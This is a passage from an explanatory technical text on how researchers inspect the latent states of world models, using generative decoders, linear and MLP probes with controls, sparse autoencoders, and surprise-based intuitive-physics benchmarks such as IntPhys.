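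Comparing samples from different latent states helps with the first problem. The inspector can encode a scene with a blue cube and check whether the samples turn blue. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) made this kind of comparison for a decoder that writes image captions. Over 24 images, the share of caption words that had to be edited averaged 1.6% when only the decoder's random seed changed and 82.9% when only the latent changed, so the latent determined almost everything in the captions.

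### From photographs to robot video

Bordes and colleagues applied RCDM to encoders trained without labels. Such encoders usually learn to give similar vectors to altered copies of a photograph, such as a crop or a greyscale version. Samples generated from the encoders' vectors still preserved the object's size, the background's colours and whether the photograph was greyscale, although researchers had often assumed that the encoders discarded such differences. Samples varied much more when they were generated from the output of the projector, an extra network that researchers use in training and then discard.

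*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) used RCDM to turn a model's predictions into pictures. The model, I-JEPA, predicts the latent states of hidden blocks of a photograph from the visible part. The researchers froze the model, averaged the predictor's output for a hidden block into a single vector, and trained the decoder for 300,000 iterations. The samples consistently showed the right part of the object in the right pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, while the background and fine details varied. Averaging can discard detail, so the predictor's full output may have contained more detail than the samples show.

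V-JEPA extended the approach to video in 2024. Its decoder received only the predicted states of the hidden regions, so it could not fill a gap by, for example, continuing a road from the visible video. The generated regions still fitted the visible video in space and time, so the predictions must have contained information about what belonged there. Smooth motion within a region is weaker evidence, because a decoder trained on video can produce it without using information from the latent states.

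Maes and colleagues used a decoder to show the futures LeWorldModel predicts from an agent's actions. They encoded three real frames, ran the predictor forward with recorded actions and decoded the results. On PushT, the imagined agent and block closely followed the real ones. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the decoded rollout preserved the scene's layout and the cube's movement but lost the gripper's angle at longer horizons. They link this to their probes, which also recovered rotation poorly.

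*RoboJEPA* uses a much larger decoder, a diffusion model with about 800 million parameters, to draw real robot scenes:

| | LeWorldModel | RoboJEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Latent state for one frame | 192 numbers | 300 patches × 1,664 numbers = 499,200 |
| Values in one decoded frame | 150,528 | 230,400 |
| Type of decoder | Deterministic | Diffusion |
| Frames drawn for each encoded frame | 1 | About 4 |

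RoboJEPA's latent state contains more numbers than the frame it describes, so it could preserve a lot of visual detail. The decoder still has to supply some of the motion, because the encoder receives only every fourth frame, or five per second, while the decoder produces video at 20 frames per second. In a 33-frame clip, the encoder receives nine frames and the decoder fills in the other 24. If a gripper touches an object between two encoded frames, the decoder determines how the contact looks.

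During training, the decoder receives a video with a different amount of noise $t_\nu$ in each frame $\nu$ and learns to predict the clean version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_\nu \lVert D_\phi(x_{t_\nu}^{(\nu)}, t_\nu, z) - x_0^{(\nu)} \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean video in compressed form, and a separate frozen network converts the result to pixels. Although training uses 1,000 noise levels, the decoder needs only two denoising steps to generate a video. *RoboJEPA* attributes this to the detail in the latent states, which leaves "nearly" one possible picture. But using so few steps can reduce variety. At the first step the decoder receives pure noise, so its best prediction is the average of all videos compatible with the latent states. Only one step then remains to move away from that average. An inspector who wants to apply the rule about variation should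 therefore draw samples with more steps.

The researchers used the same encoder and decoder to compare predictors ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Decoded rollouts from the larger predictors showed cloth-like folding and the gripper making contact with objects, while those from the smaller ones blurred these interactions. Since the decoder was the same, the improvement must have come from the predicted states.

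### Would the decoder draw a good picture anyway?

A powerful generative decoder learns what scenes normally look like, so it may produce a convincing image from a latent state that contains very little information. When Bordes and colleagues added a little random noise to representations, RCDM still produced realistic-looking images, including a two-headed dog and a cross between an elephant and a horse. It also produced clear images from mixtures of two photographs' representations.

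World models can produce similar mixtures. As with Wong's path that goes either left or right, a deterministic predictor trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible latent states. A diffusion decoder could still turn that average into a sharp picture, so how realistic the picture looks doesn't show what the latent state contains.

A direct test is to give the decoder the wrong latent state. The inspector shuffles the states among scenes and measures how much worse the pictures become:

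$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[d(D(z_j), x_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[d(D(z_i), x_i)\big], \qquad j \neq i$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two images, and $z_j$ comes from a different scene than $x_i$. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the decoder produces much the same picture regardless of its input. A small object hardly affects a whole-image score, so the inspector should also measure the feature in question, such as the block's position.

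The inspector can also give the decoder random vectors, the same constant vector for every scene, or no latent information. RoboJEPA's decoder suits the last option because its training replaced the latent states with zeros in 10% of cases. The pictures it produces from zeros reflect what it learned in training, without any information about the scene.

*JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* (2026) tested whether the latent's content matters in a joint-embedding model that proposes parameters for optimisation problems and doesn't draw images. When the decoder received the same latent every time, it scored 137.8 ± 70.1, statistically indistinguishable from the full system. A second test protocol suggested that the latent did matter, so it remains unclear how much it contributed. The researchers also tried ten random decoders, and the choice of decoder made little difference to the scores. They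 note that this doesn't settle the question about the latent, because replacing the decoder only tests whether the decoder's particular weights matter.

As another check, Bordes and colleagues passed their samples back through the frozen encoder and ranked 50,000 images by how close their representations were to each sample's. For the encoder Dino, the original image had an average rank of 1.00, meaning it was almost always the closest match. Three other encoders trained without labels scored between 1.00 and 1.16. An encoder trained on class labels scored 5.65, probably because it gives similar vectors to many images of the same class.

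These ranks show that the samples agreed with the representations, but not that the representations determined everything in the samples. If an encoder ignores colour, a red cube and a blue cube will both pass the test. Re-encoding can detect pictures that contradict the latent state, but not details the decoder added that the state doesn't specify.

Testing a decoder on scenes held out of its training shows whether it has merely memorised pictures. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trained a small decoder on LeWorldModel's latent states, and its reconstructions of held-out images became steadily more accurate during training. Success on an unfamiliar scene is good evidence that the latent state describes it, but failure is harder to interpret because the decoder may be at fault. Bordes and colleagues trained an RCDM decoder on ordinary photographs, and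 it drew poor pictures from representations of street maps in which flat colours mark the types of object. A second decoder, trained on such maps but using the same frozen encoder, reproduced them almost exactly, which shows that the representations already contained the information.

Probes provide evidence that doesn't depend on how a picture looks. Bordes and colleagues found that linear probes were about ten percentage points less accurate on projector representations, which also produced more varied samples.

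For LeWorldModel, the evidence is less consistent. *MotionJEPA* (2026) trained lightweight decoders on several frozen models and found that LeWorldModel's reconstructions kept the static background but largely lost the moving parts in two tasks, including TwoRoom, where the agent is a dot moving between two rooms. Yet Maes and colleagues' own probe recovered the dot's position almost perfectly. The discrepancy seems more likely to come from a difference between the two trained copies of LeWorldModel than from the decoder missing the dot. A decoder trained on pixel error can easily miss a dot even when the latent state contains its position, but *MotionJEPA* reports that its reconstructions agree with its own probes. Running the probe and the decoder on the same copy would settle which explanation is right.

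An inspector can also use a weaker decoder, which has less capacity to store typical scenes and fill in missing details. If a small network can draw the block in the right place, the latent state probably contains the block's position in an accessible form. But even a simple decoder can add details that aren't in the latent state. In LeWAM's imagined rollouts of a lifting task, irrelevant blocks were either missing or in the wrong place. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* attributes the misplaced blocks to the decoder "hallucinating", although the latent state could also have recorded the wrong position. If a block kept appearing in the same wrong place when the decoder was given latent states from other scenes, the decoder would be the likely source of the error.

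## What can be read from latent states with probes?

A decoder can draw details that the latent state doesn't contain. A probe is less likely to do this because it outputs one quantity, such as a ball's height, that researchers can check against the true value. But they have to choose the quantity in advance and need recordings that include it. Simulators provide these values directly, and for Atari games researchers read them from the console's memory.

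### Fitting a probe

Probing a finished model takes four steps:

1. Freeze the model, run it over recorded episodes, and store each latent state $z_i$ with the true value $y_i$.
2. Set aside some whole episodes for testing. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a probe that has trained on one can score well on the next from memory.
3. Fit the probe to the remaining episodes.
4. Compute R-squared on the episodes set aside.

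The standard linear probe is ridge regression, which predicts $y$ as a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent state:

$$\min_{w,b} \; \sum_i \big(y_i - w^\top z_i - b\big)^2 + \rho \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

The penalty $\rho$ keeps the weights $w$ small, so the probe is less likely to fit noise. The weights define a direction in latent space along which the predicted quantity increases.

A probe may score low only because it had too few training examples. In *PhyLatent* (2026), a ridge probe for the physical state of LeWorldModel's cube task reached an R-squared of 0.27 with 1% of the training data and 0.74 with all of it.

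### What a powerful probe can work out by itself

A linear probe misses information that the latent state encodes nonlinearly, so researchers usually train a small neural network (an MLP) as a second probe. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) used 50,000 latent states to train each kind of probe and 5,000 to test it. Adding a physical training target to the world model made the agent's position in TwoRoom harder for the linear probe to recover but easier for the MLP, which means the model had encoded the position more precisely but less linearly.

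The MLP's extra power also makes its score harder to interpret. Suppose a latent state stores only the last three positions of an object that is sliding to a halt. An MLP could learn to compute the last two speeds from these positions and divide the later by the earlier to get the drag on the object. The probe would then decode drag even though the model had never computed it. More generally, a strong enough probe can undo any transformation that preserves information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, passed the state of a simulated cart and pole through an invertible nonlinear function. Linear probes then did poorly, while nonlinear ones still recovered the state perfectly.

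Controls help separate the model's contribution from the probe's. A probe on raw pixels shows whether the quantity was already easy to read from the input. A probe on an untrained copy of the network shows what information the architecture preserves without training. Shuffling the true values among the frames removes the link between them, so a sound probe should score about zero.

A probe's accuracy should be compared with what blind guessing would achieve. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) trained probes to recover a maze's layout from the memory of several world models. In the smaller maze, always giving the same answer was right for 80.8% of wall positions, so a probe with 85% accuracy would have beaten guessing by only 4.2 percentage points.

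### Finding the ball in Breakout and Pong

Xinyu Zhang used all three controls in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, which compares two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS uses a separate tokenizer to compress each frame into 16 discrete tokens and a ten-layer transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, with a network that narrows to a bottleneck and widens again. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game and fitted ridge and MLP probes at every layer. The table gives R-squared for Breakout at each model's best layer.

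| | Ball, across the screen | Ball, height | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, MLP | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

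The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score reveal little about the world models, because a linear probe on the pixels does just as well. The results for the ball are more informative. An R-squared of 0.85 for its horizontal position means that the typical error is about 39% of the standard deviation, and 0.58 for its height means about 65%. The linear probe therefore shows roughly which column the ball is in but gives a poor estimate of when it will reach the paddle.

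In the shuffled-label control, the probes scored −0.5 instead of zero, so they were fitting noise in the training frames. The pixel probe could fit noise even more easily, because it had 12,288 values per frame and each round of cross-validation trained on only 8,000 frames. Its score of −1.31 shows that this particular probe failed, but not that the ball is hard to find in the pixels.

Most of the information that probes found in IRIS was already in the tokenizer's output, before the model predicted anything. Probes on that output alone scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised this to only 0.85. Zhang suggests that the tokenizer encodes where things are and the transformer handles change over time. This is plausible, but probing single frames for positions can't test it. Probing for the ball's velocity, which can't be read from a single frame, would better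 show what the transformer adds.

In DIAMOND, probe scores depended heavily on the layer. Linear probes scored as low as −1.45 in the early layers and 0.81 at the bottleneck. In one later layer, the linear probe scored −0.27 and the MLP probe 0.91. Both world models did better on Pong, where DIAMOND's linear probe score for the ball was 0.98. Zhang suggests that the ball is easier to track in Pong because the scene is simpler and has no bricks.

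### Does a larger push show that the model uses the direction?

In the intervention on IRIS, a push of size $\alpha$ moved the transformer's hidden state $h$ along the probe's direction $\hat w$, and Zhang scored the effect on the predicted tokens by KL divergence:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat w, \qquad \text{change} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid h')\big)$$

The correlation between push and change, about 0.97 for the ball and the paddle, is much weaker evidence of specific use than it appears. For small pushes, KL divergence grows approximately with the square of the distance in any direction that affects the output:

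$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, \hat w^\top F \hat w$$

Here $F$ measures the output's sensitivity to the hidden state. If the push sizes $\alpha$ are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ correlate at 0.968. A random direction could therefore produce much the same correlation, but Zhang didn't test one.

Pushes along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as pushes along the ball's, which Zhang takes as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. But pushes of the same length may not correspond to the same movement on the screen, so the two effects aren't directly comparable.

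A more specific test would shift the latent state along the probe's direction until the probe's predicted ball position moves ten pixels to the right, then generate the next frame and measure where the ball appears. If the model uses that direction for the ball's position, the ball should move about ten pixels while the paddle stays where it was. Zhang acknowledges that moving the state along a single direction is a coarse intervention.

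Another experiment replaced each of the 16 tokens in turn. Replacing the token that covers the score and part of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens.

### LeWorldModel compared with two other planners

Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel on PushT alongside DINO-WM and PLDM. PLDM is another joint-embedding model that learns from pixels, but its loss has seven terms, compared with LeWorldModel's two. The table gives the Pearson correlation between predicted and true values, with the mean squared error in brackets.

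| Quantity | Probe | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | Linear | 0.977 (1.888) | 0.955 (0.090) | 0.974 (0.052) |
| | MLP | 0.999 (0.003) | 0.993 (0.014) | 0.998 (0.004) |
| Block's position | Linear | 0.997 (0.006) | 0.938 (0.122) | 0.986 (0.029) |
| | MLP | 0.999 (0.002) | 0.994 (0.011) | 0.999 (0.001) |
| Block's angle | Linear | 0.979 (0.050) | 0.745 (0.446) | 0.902 (0.187) |
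| | MLP | 0.995 (0.009) | 0.972 (0.056) | 0.990 (0.021) |

LeWorldModel beats PLDM on every measure. DINO-WM is ahead on the block's angle, possibly because its image encoder was pretrained on about 124 million images. For LeWorldModel and PLDM, the linear probes' errors are almost exactly $1 - r^2$, which suggests that the true values were scaled to a variance of 1. If so, R-squared is about 1 minus the error. That gives about 0.95, 0.97 and 0.81 for LeWorldModel on the three quantities, and about −0.9 for DINO-WM's linear probe for the agent's position, despite its correlation of 0.977.

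Angles are hard to read with a linear probe because 359° and 1° are close together but have very different values. Probing for the angle's sine and cosine avoids this jump. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) repeated the PushT probes on a modified LeWorldModel. Its linear score on the angle was slightly worse, and it gives the nonlinearity of rotation as a likely reason. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) trained a variant to predict the effects of action sequences of different lengths. Its linear probe was also worse on the angle, but its MLP probe was the most accurate on all three quantities.

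On the task where a robot arm moves a cube, LeWorldModel's linear probes recovered the gripper's position with a correlation of 0.991, but its rotation with only 0.124 and the arm's joint speeds with 0.095. The encoder takes one frame at a time, and a still image doesn't show speed. A probe can therefore recover speed only from regularities in the recordings, such as the arm usually moving quickly in certain poses.

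Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also found that probes recovered velocities less accurately than positions in Dreamer 3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error with shuffled labels. Errors were mostly between 0% and 7% for positions and between 3% and 22% for velocities. When they cut the input of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel from three frames to one, the velocity error rose to about 130%, worse than with shuffled labels.

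In TwoRoom, LeWorldModel matched PLDM's probe scores but reached its goals less often. Maes and colleagues conclude that the problem must lie in the predictor or the planner. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider reproduced this kind of failure by giving a planner a perfect simulator and then adding noise to the simulator's transitions. Rewards fell while probes of the current state stayed at an R-squared of 1, because the noise affected only the predictions.

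### Quantities that no single frame shows

PokeWorld is a simulation designed to test whether models learn physical properties that they can't see. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built it around a robot finger that pushes an object across a flat arena. In each episode the object has a different mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and stiffness $k$, but it always looks the same. Its velocity $v$ follows

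$$m\dot v = f_c - \gamma m v + f_w, \qquad f_c = k\, d^{3/2}\, n$$

where $f_c$ is the force from the finger, $f_w$ the force from the walls, $d$ how far the finger presses into the object, and $n$ the direction of contact. Mass determines how much a push changes the object's speed, and drag how quickly a gliding object slows down. Stiffness determines how sharply the contact force peaks, but it hardly affects the object's motion.

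A probe could score poorly because the sensors didn't capture the property. To check for this, Tan and colleagues trained a GRU, a small recurrent network, to estimate each property directly from 16 steps of sensor data. They then trained several joint-embedding world models on 4,000 episodes. The models differed in their inputs and in what they had to predict besides future latent states. The team fitted ridge probes on 1,600 other episodes and tested them on 800 more. The table shows R-squared for stretches that include contact with the finger.

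| Received by the model | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Finger motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
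| GRU given all the sensor data | – | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Probes could decode stiffness from a model that had to predict touch from images, but not from one that received touch data without having to predict it. When Tan and colleagues removed the moments of contact from the touch loss, the score for stiffness fell from 0.49 to zero.

A model trained with squared error learns to predict the average outcome, so encoding a property helps only if the property changes that average. Stiffness barely changes where an object will be, so a model that predicts only future latent states gains little from encoding it. Stiffness does change the peak force, so encoding it helps predict touch.

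The same reasoning applies to how far ahead a model predicts. An object's speed makes little difference to the next frame but a large difference 16 frames later. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead to a model that saw only images raised the probe's score for velocity from 0.30 to 0.64.

The GRU's scores serve as a reference, but a world model can exceed them. One that Tan and colleagues trained directly on the true properties reached 0.46 for drag, above the GRU's 0.41.

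In a repeat of the experiment on recordings of real robots, the untrained network was an essential control. A probe recovered the current contact force with an R-squared of 0.88 from a model that both received and predicted force, but it scored 0.91 on the same network before training. Training had preserved information that the input layers already passed through. When the model received force but didn't have to predict it, training destroyed that information and the score fell to −0.16.

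### Decodable but unused, used but hardly decodable

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the models' forecasts depended on the hidden properties. They measured how much a forecast, such as the distance an object will travel, changes with a property $\theta$ when the starting state and the other properties stay the same. They then divided this by the corresponding slope in the simulator:

$$S = \frac{\beta_{\hat y \mid \theta}}{\beta_{y \mid \theta}}$$

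A ratio of 1 means the forecast depends on the property as strongly as the real outcome does, and a ratio of 0 means the forecast does not depend on it.

When the object was gliding freely, the model that received and predicted every sensor stream made forecasts that were too short overall but shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate (a ratio of 1.04). Yet the linear probe scored only 0.12 for drag on stretches with contact. Part of this gap comes from comparing different situations, since drag is evident mainly when nothing is touching the object. On free glides the probe did much better, though still well below the GRU, which recovered drag almost perfectly at 0.99.

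The remaining gap may exist because the model encodes the effects of drag rather than drag itself. An object that starts gliding at speed $v_0$ with drag coefficient $\gamma$ travels $v_0(1-e^{-\gamma t})/\gamma$ in time $t$. A latent state could store that distance, from which a weighted sum can't extract $\gamma$. The MLP probes might have tested this explanation, but they scored only 0.05 for drag on contact stretches, below the linear probe. An MLP can represent any weighted sum, so the lower score means that the MLP probes were poorly fitted.

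The opposite mismatch appeared in a model that Tan and colleagues trained to predict simple expressions of each hidden property, such as the change in the logarithm of a gliding object's speed. The probe recovered drag from this model almost perfectly on free glides, but the model wrongly predicted that objects would travel further when drag was higher.

The next table compares this model with a similar one trained without the extra targets and with one that received the true properties as input. Each test starts when the property matters, such as just before a push.

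| | No extra targets | Extra targets | True properties given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass: probe score | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass: slope ratio for the effect of a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Drag: probe score | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag: slope ratio after release | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Stiffness: probe score | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness: slope ratio for a push against a retreat | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

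The extra targets made mass and drag much easier to decode but changed the forecasts far less, partly because of how the model learned to predict. Tan and colleagues froze the model trained with extra targets and trained new prediction heads on its latent states. A head trained to match future latent states predicted the effect of a push with a relative error of 0.34, while a head trained on the effect itself had an error of 0.19 and a slope ratio for mass of 0.60. On the model trained without extra targets, the same change in training also reduced the error to 0.19, but the slope ratio stayed at 0.06. Lower error alone therefore didn't show that a head was using mass.

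PokeWorld is two-dimensional, and its models have only about five million parameters. Larger models may encode more of these properties without special targets. Researchers have also probed large video encoders layer by layer for physical quantities.

### What training can guarantee

Theory offers some guarantees about what a latent state will contain, under strict assumptions. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) summarises a result by Klindt and colleagues for a class of worlds with steady statistics and additive noise. In these worlds, models of LeWorldModel's type recover the true variables up to a linear transformation if those variables are Gaussian, so a linear probe should be able to read them. A task with sudden contacts, like PushT, may not meet these conditions.

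Recovering the state doesn't guarantee that a model has learned what actions do. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) studies a simple linear world, $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ is noise. Suppose the recorded agent always chose its action by a fixed rule, $a_t = Kz_t$. Then

$$z_{t+1} = (A + BK)\,z_t + \xi_t$$

and the recordings determine only the sum $A + BK$. A model could predict every recorded step as well as possible and still be wrong about what a different action would do. To learn $B$, it needs recordings in which the agent did different things in the same state.

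The guarantee also doesn't give individual numbers in the latent state a fixed meaning. If $Q$ is a rotation, then $\lVert Q\hat z - Qz \rVert = \lVert \hat z - z \rVert$, and rotating a cloud of Gaussian points spread equally in all directions leaves its distribution unchanged. LeWorldModel's loss is therefore the same for a latent state and a rotated copy, as long as the predictor rotates with it. A linear probe works equally well on both, but someone who inspects the 17th number alone may find a mixture of the block's angle and the agent's position. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a training method that recovers the separate variables without labels. The method did better than the ordinary one in six tests where mixing causes trouble, including image editing, planning from few examples and detecting surprising events.

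### Looking for features without labels

Probes can only find what an inspector thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns without labels. It turns a latent state $h$ into a longer list of features $c$, most of them zero, and reconstructs the state from that list:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert D(E(h)) - h \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert c \rVert_1, \qquad c = E(h)$$

The second term penalises active features. *Position* (2025) explains that the list of features can be longer than the original state because its sparsity limits the autoencoder, rather than its size. A person then looks at the frames where a feature is active and tries to work out what they have in common.

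In *Distilling Symbols from Perceptual World Models*, Saldyt and Zand added the sparsity penalty to Dreamer 3's training in Crafter. They then correlated the numbers in its recurrent state with the materials in view, such as wood and stone. The penalty concentrated information about each material in single numbers, whereas in the ordinary agent it was spread over many. The evidence is preliminary because they judged the correlations by eye. The concentrated features also come from a modified agent, which earned slightly less reward than the ordinary one. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* reports that Dreamer 3's memory is already sparse and that small parts of the network are enough to preserve task performance.

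Sparse features may be unrelated to an agent's behaviour. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore trained the features of a game-playing agent to predict its action scores as well as to reconstruct its internal state. This favours features related to the agent's choices, but a correlation between those features and its actions is then no longer independent evidence that the features matter to behaviour. *PhyLatent* raises the same concern about probing a model for quantities close to its training targets.

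Another approach is to make the world model's own latent states sparse. *LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade et al., 2026) modifies LeWorldModel so that every number in the latent state is zero or positive. In a navigation task whose zones push the agent in different ways, the set of active features identified the current zone with 94% to 99% accuracy, while their sizes gave a better estimate of the agent's position. The active set still changed at the zone boundaries when nothing in the image marked them, so the model must have learned the zones from how the agent moved.

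These latent states are only moderately sparse, with roughly 30% to 65% of the features active. If a third of the numbers in a 384-number latent state are active, an inspector has about 130 numbers to interpret in every frame.

On the robot-arm task, changes in the set of active features correlated at 0.87 with the arm's movement and at 0.05 with the gripper touching the cube, although Kuang and colleagues had expected the set to change on contact. After they added a loss that discouraged changes between neighbouring frames, the correlation rose to 0.61 for contact and fell to 0.40 for arm movement. Planning success stayed the same, so good performance on the task hadn't depended on marking contact in this way.

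## Does prediction error show that a video model understands physics?

Researchers use surprise, the gap between predicted and actual latent states, to test whether a video model's predictions fit basic physical facts, such as that solid objects don't vanish or pass through each other. Unlike a probe, this measure doesn't require labelled recordings.

### A test from infant research

Developmental psychologists devised the violation-of-expectation test for subjects who can't answer questions. An infant watches two similar scenes, one of which shows a physically impossible event, and the experimenter measures how long the infant looks at each. Longer looking at the impossible scene suggests that it contradicted something the infant expected. Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published a study of this kind in 1985, on whether five-month-olds expect hidden objects to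 go on existing. Infants may also look longer at a scene because it is more visually interesting, so experimenters usually let them get used to similar scenes first.

With a video model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the test to V-JEPA, a joint-embedding model that learns from ordinary videos by predicting the latent states of hidden regions. They slide a short window along the video. The model receives the first $C$ frames of the window and predicts the latent states of the next $M$:

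$$S_t = \lVert p_\phi(f_\theta(V_{t:t+C})) - g_\psi(V_{t:t+C+M}) \rVert_1$$

Here $V$ is the video, $f_\theta$ the encoder and $p_\phi$ the predictor. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, $g_\psi$, computes the actual latent states from the whole window, and the measure uses only those for the last $M$ frames. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences.

Suppose two clips each show a ball rolling behind a screen, and then the screen drops. The ball is still there in one clip and gone in the other. The clips are identical until the screen drops, so the model makes the same prediction for both. If it predicts latent states like those of a scene with a ball, the clip with the missing ball will have the larger error.

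A model that had larger errors for any empty scene would also pass this test. The IntPhys benchmark guards against such biases by presenting videos in sets of four. For the ball, a set could look like this:

| | Ball there when the screen drops | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|
| Ball rolled behind the screen | Possible | Impossible |
| No ball rolled behind the screen | Impossible | Possible |

A model with larger errors for empty scenes would get the top pair right and the bottom pair wrong, scoring 50%, the same as guessing.

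To score a whole clip, researchers either average $S_t$ over all windows or take the largest value. Suppose a clip has 20 windows that all score 0.56, and the missing ball raises one of them to 0.66. The average rises by 0.005, while the maximum rises by 0.10. Real changes in the average are about as small. In the object-permanence clips of IntPhys, the impossible event raised V-JEPA's average surprise by 0.008, on scores of around 0.57.

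### V-JEPA on three benchmarks

V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, both simulated benchmarks, and in 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses film of real objects. To find out which concepts accounted for these results, Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of a somewhat smaller V-JEPA and compared them with 20 untrained networks. The table gives the trained models' average percentage accuracy, with the untrained networks' in brackets. "No gain" means no significant difference between the two, and a dash means no reported result.

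| Concept | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 85.7 (51.4) | 70.7 (54.1) | 72.1 (52.5) |
| Continuity (no jumps in position) | 86.3 (51.2) | 65.0 (55.0) | – |
| Shape constancy | 83.7 (51.7) | – | – |
| Support | – | 98.1 (58.4) | – |
| Gravity | – | 74.9 (55.3) | No gain |
| Inertia | – | 62.0 (54.3) | – |
| Solidity | – | No gain | No gain |
| Colour constancy | – | No gain | – |
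| Collision | – | No gain | – |

V-JEPA did best on tests about single objects and worst on tests where objects interact. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or too fast for the model's low frame rate. The gravity and solidity tests in InfLevel-lab also depend on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time, so it can't use that clip.

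The untrained networks are an important control on GRASP. Its designers meant each video to be judged on its own, and some pairs differ in ways unrelated to physics, so networks that have learned nothing can score above 50%. The scores are also the best each model could reach, because the researchers chose the number of context frames separately for each concept. V-JEPA's accuracy fell slightly with a single setting for all concepts.

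VideoMAEv2, which trains in a similar way but predicts pixels, scored barely above the untrained networks. So did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These produce only text, so the researchers showed each model both videos and asked which one was impossible. Gemini declined to choose in 10% to 15% of cases, which counted as errors. Both language models date from 2024, so these results don't describe current models.

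Garrido and colleagues then varied V-JEPA's training. Tutorial videos gave the best results on IntPhys, while short clips of hand movements left the model close to chance. The amount of video mattered little. A model trained repeatedly on the same 128 hours of tutorials still scored above 70% on every IntPhys concept. A model with only 115 million parameters scored above 85%. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks during training lowered accuracy by about 5 points on IntPhys and about 20 on ordinary video classification. Garrido and colleagues conclude that the important factor is predicting in a learned latent space, and that a model can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects.

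### Longer occlusions and moving cameras

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark of 1,416 videos with the same four-clip design. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. The scenes are nearly photorealistic, objects stay hidden for longer, and the camera moves in many videos.

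The table shows percentage accuracy on both benchmarks. For the main IntPhys 2 set, each model's score is the best it achieved across about a dozen settings.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
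| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

People did far better even though their task was harder. They rated each video on its own, whereas V-JEPA's surprise could be compared within pairs of videos that were identical except for the impossible event. Three annotators rated each video, after watching ten ordinary clips to get used to the simulator, and the majority rating was used.

Limited memory probably explains part of the drop in scores from IntPhys to IntPhys 2. If a ball stays hidden for longer than the model's window, no window contains both the ball's disappearance and the moment it should reappear. The moving camera doesn't explain the drop, because the models also scored close to chance on videos with a fixed camera.

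Cosmos's score on the original IntPhys complicates the earlier conclusion about latent prediction. Cosmos is a video generator that predicts in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. Bordes and colleagues therefore count it as a pixel-predicting model, yet it scored 85%, close to V-JEPA 2's score. VideoMAEv2 may have failed for reasons specific to that model, such as being trained to fill in gaps instead of predicting the future.

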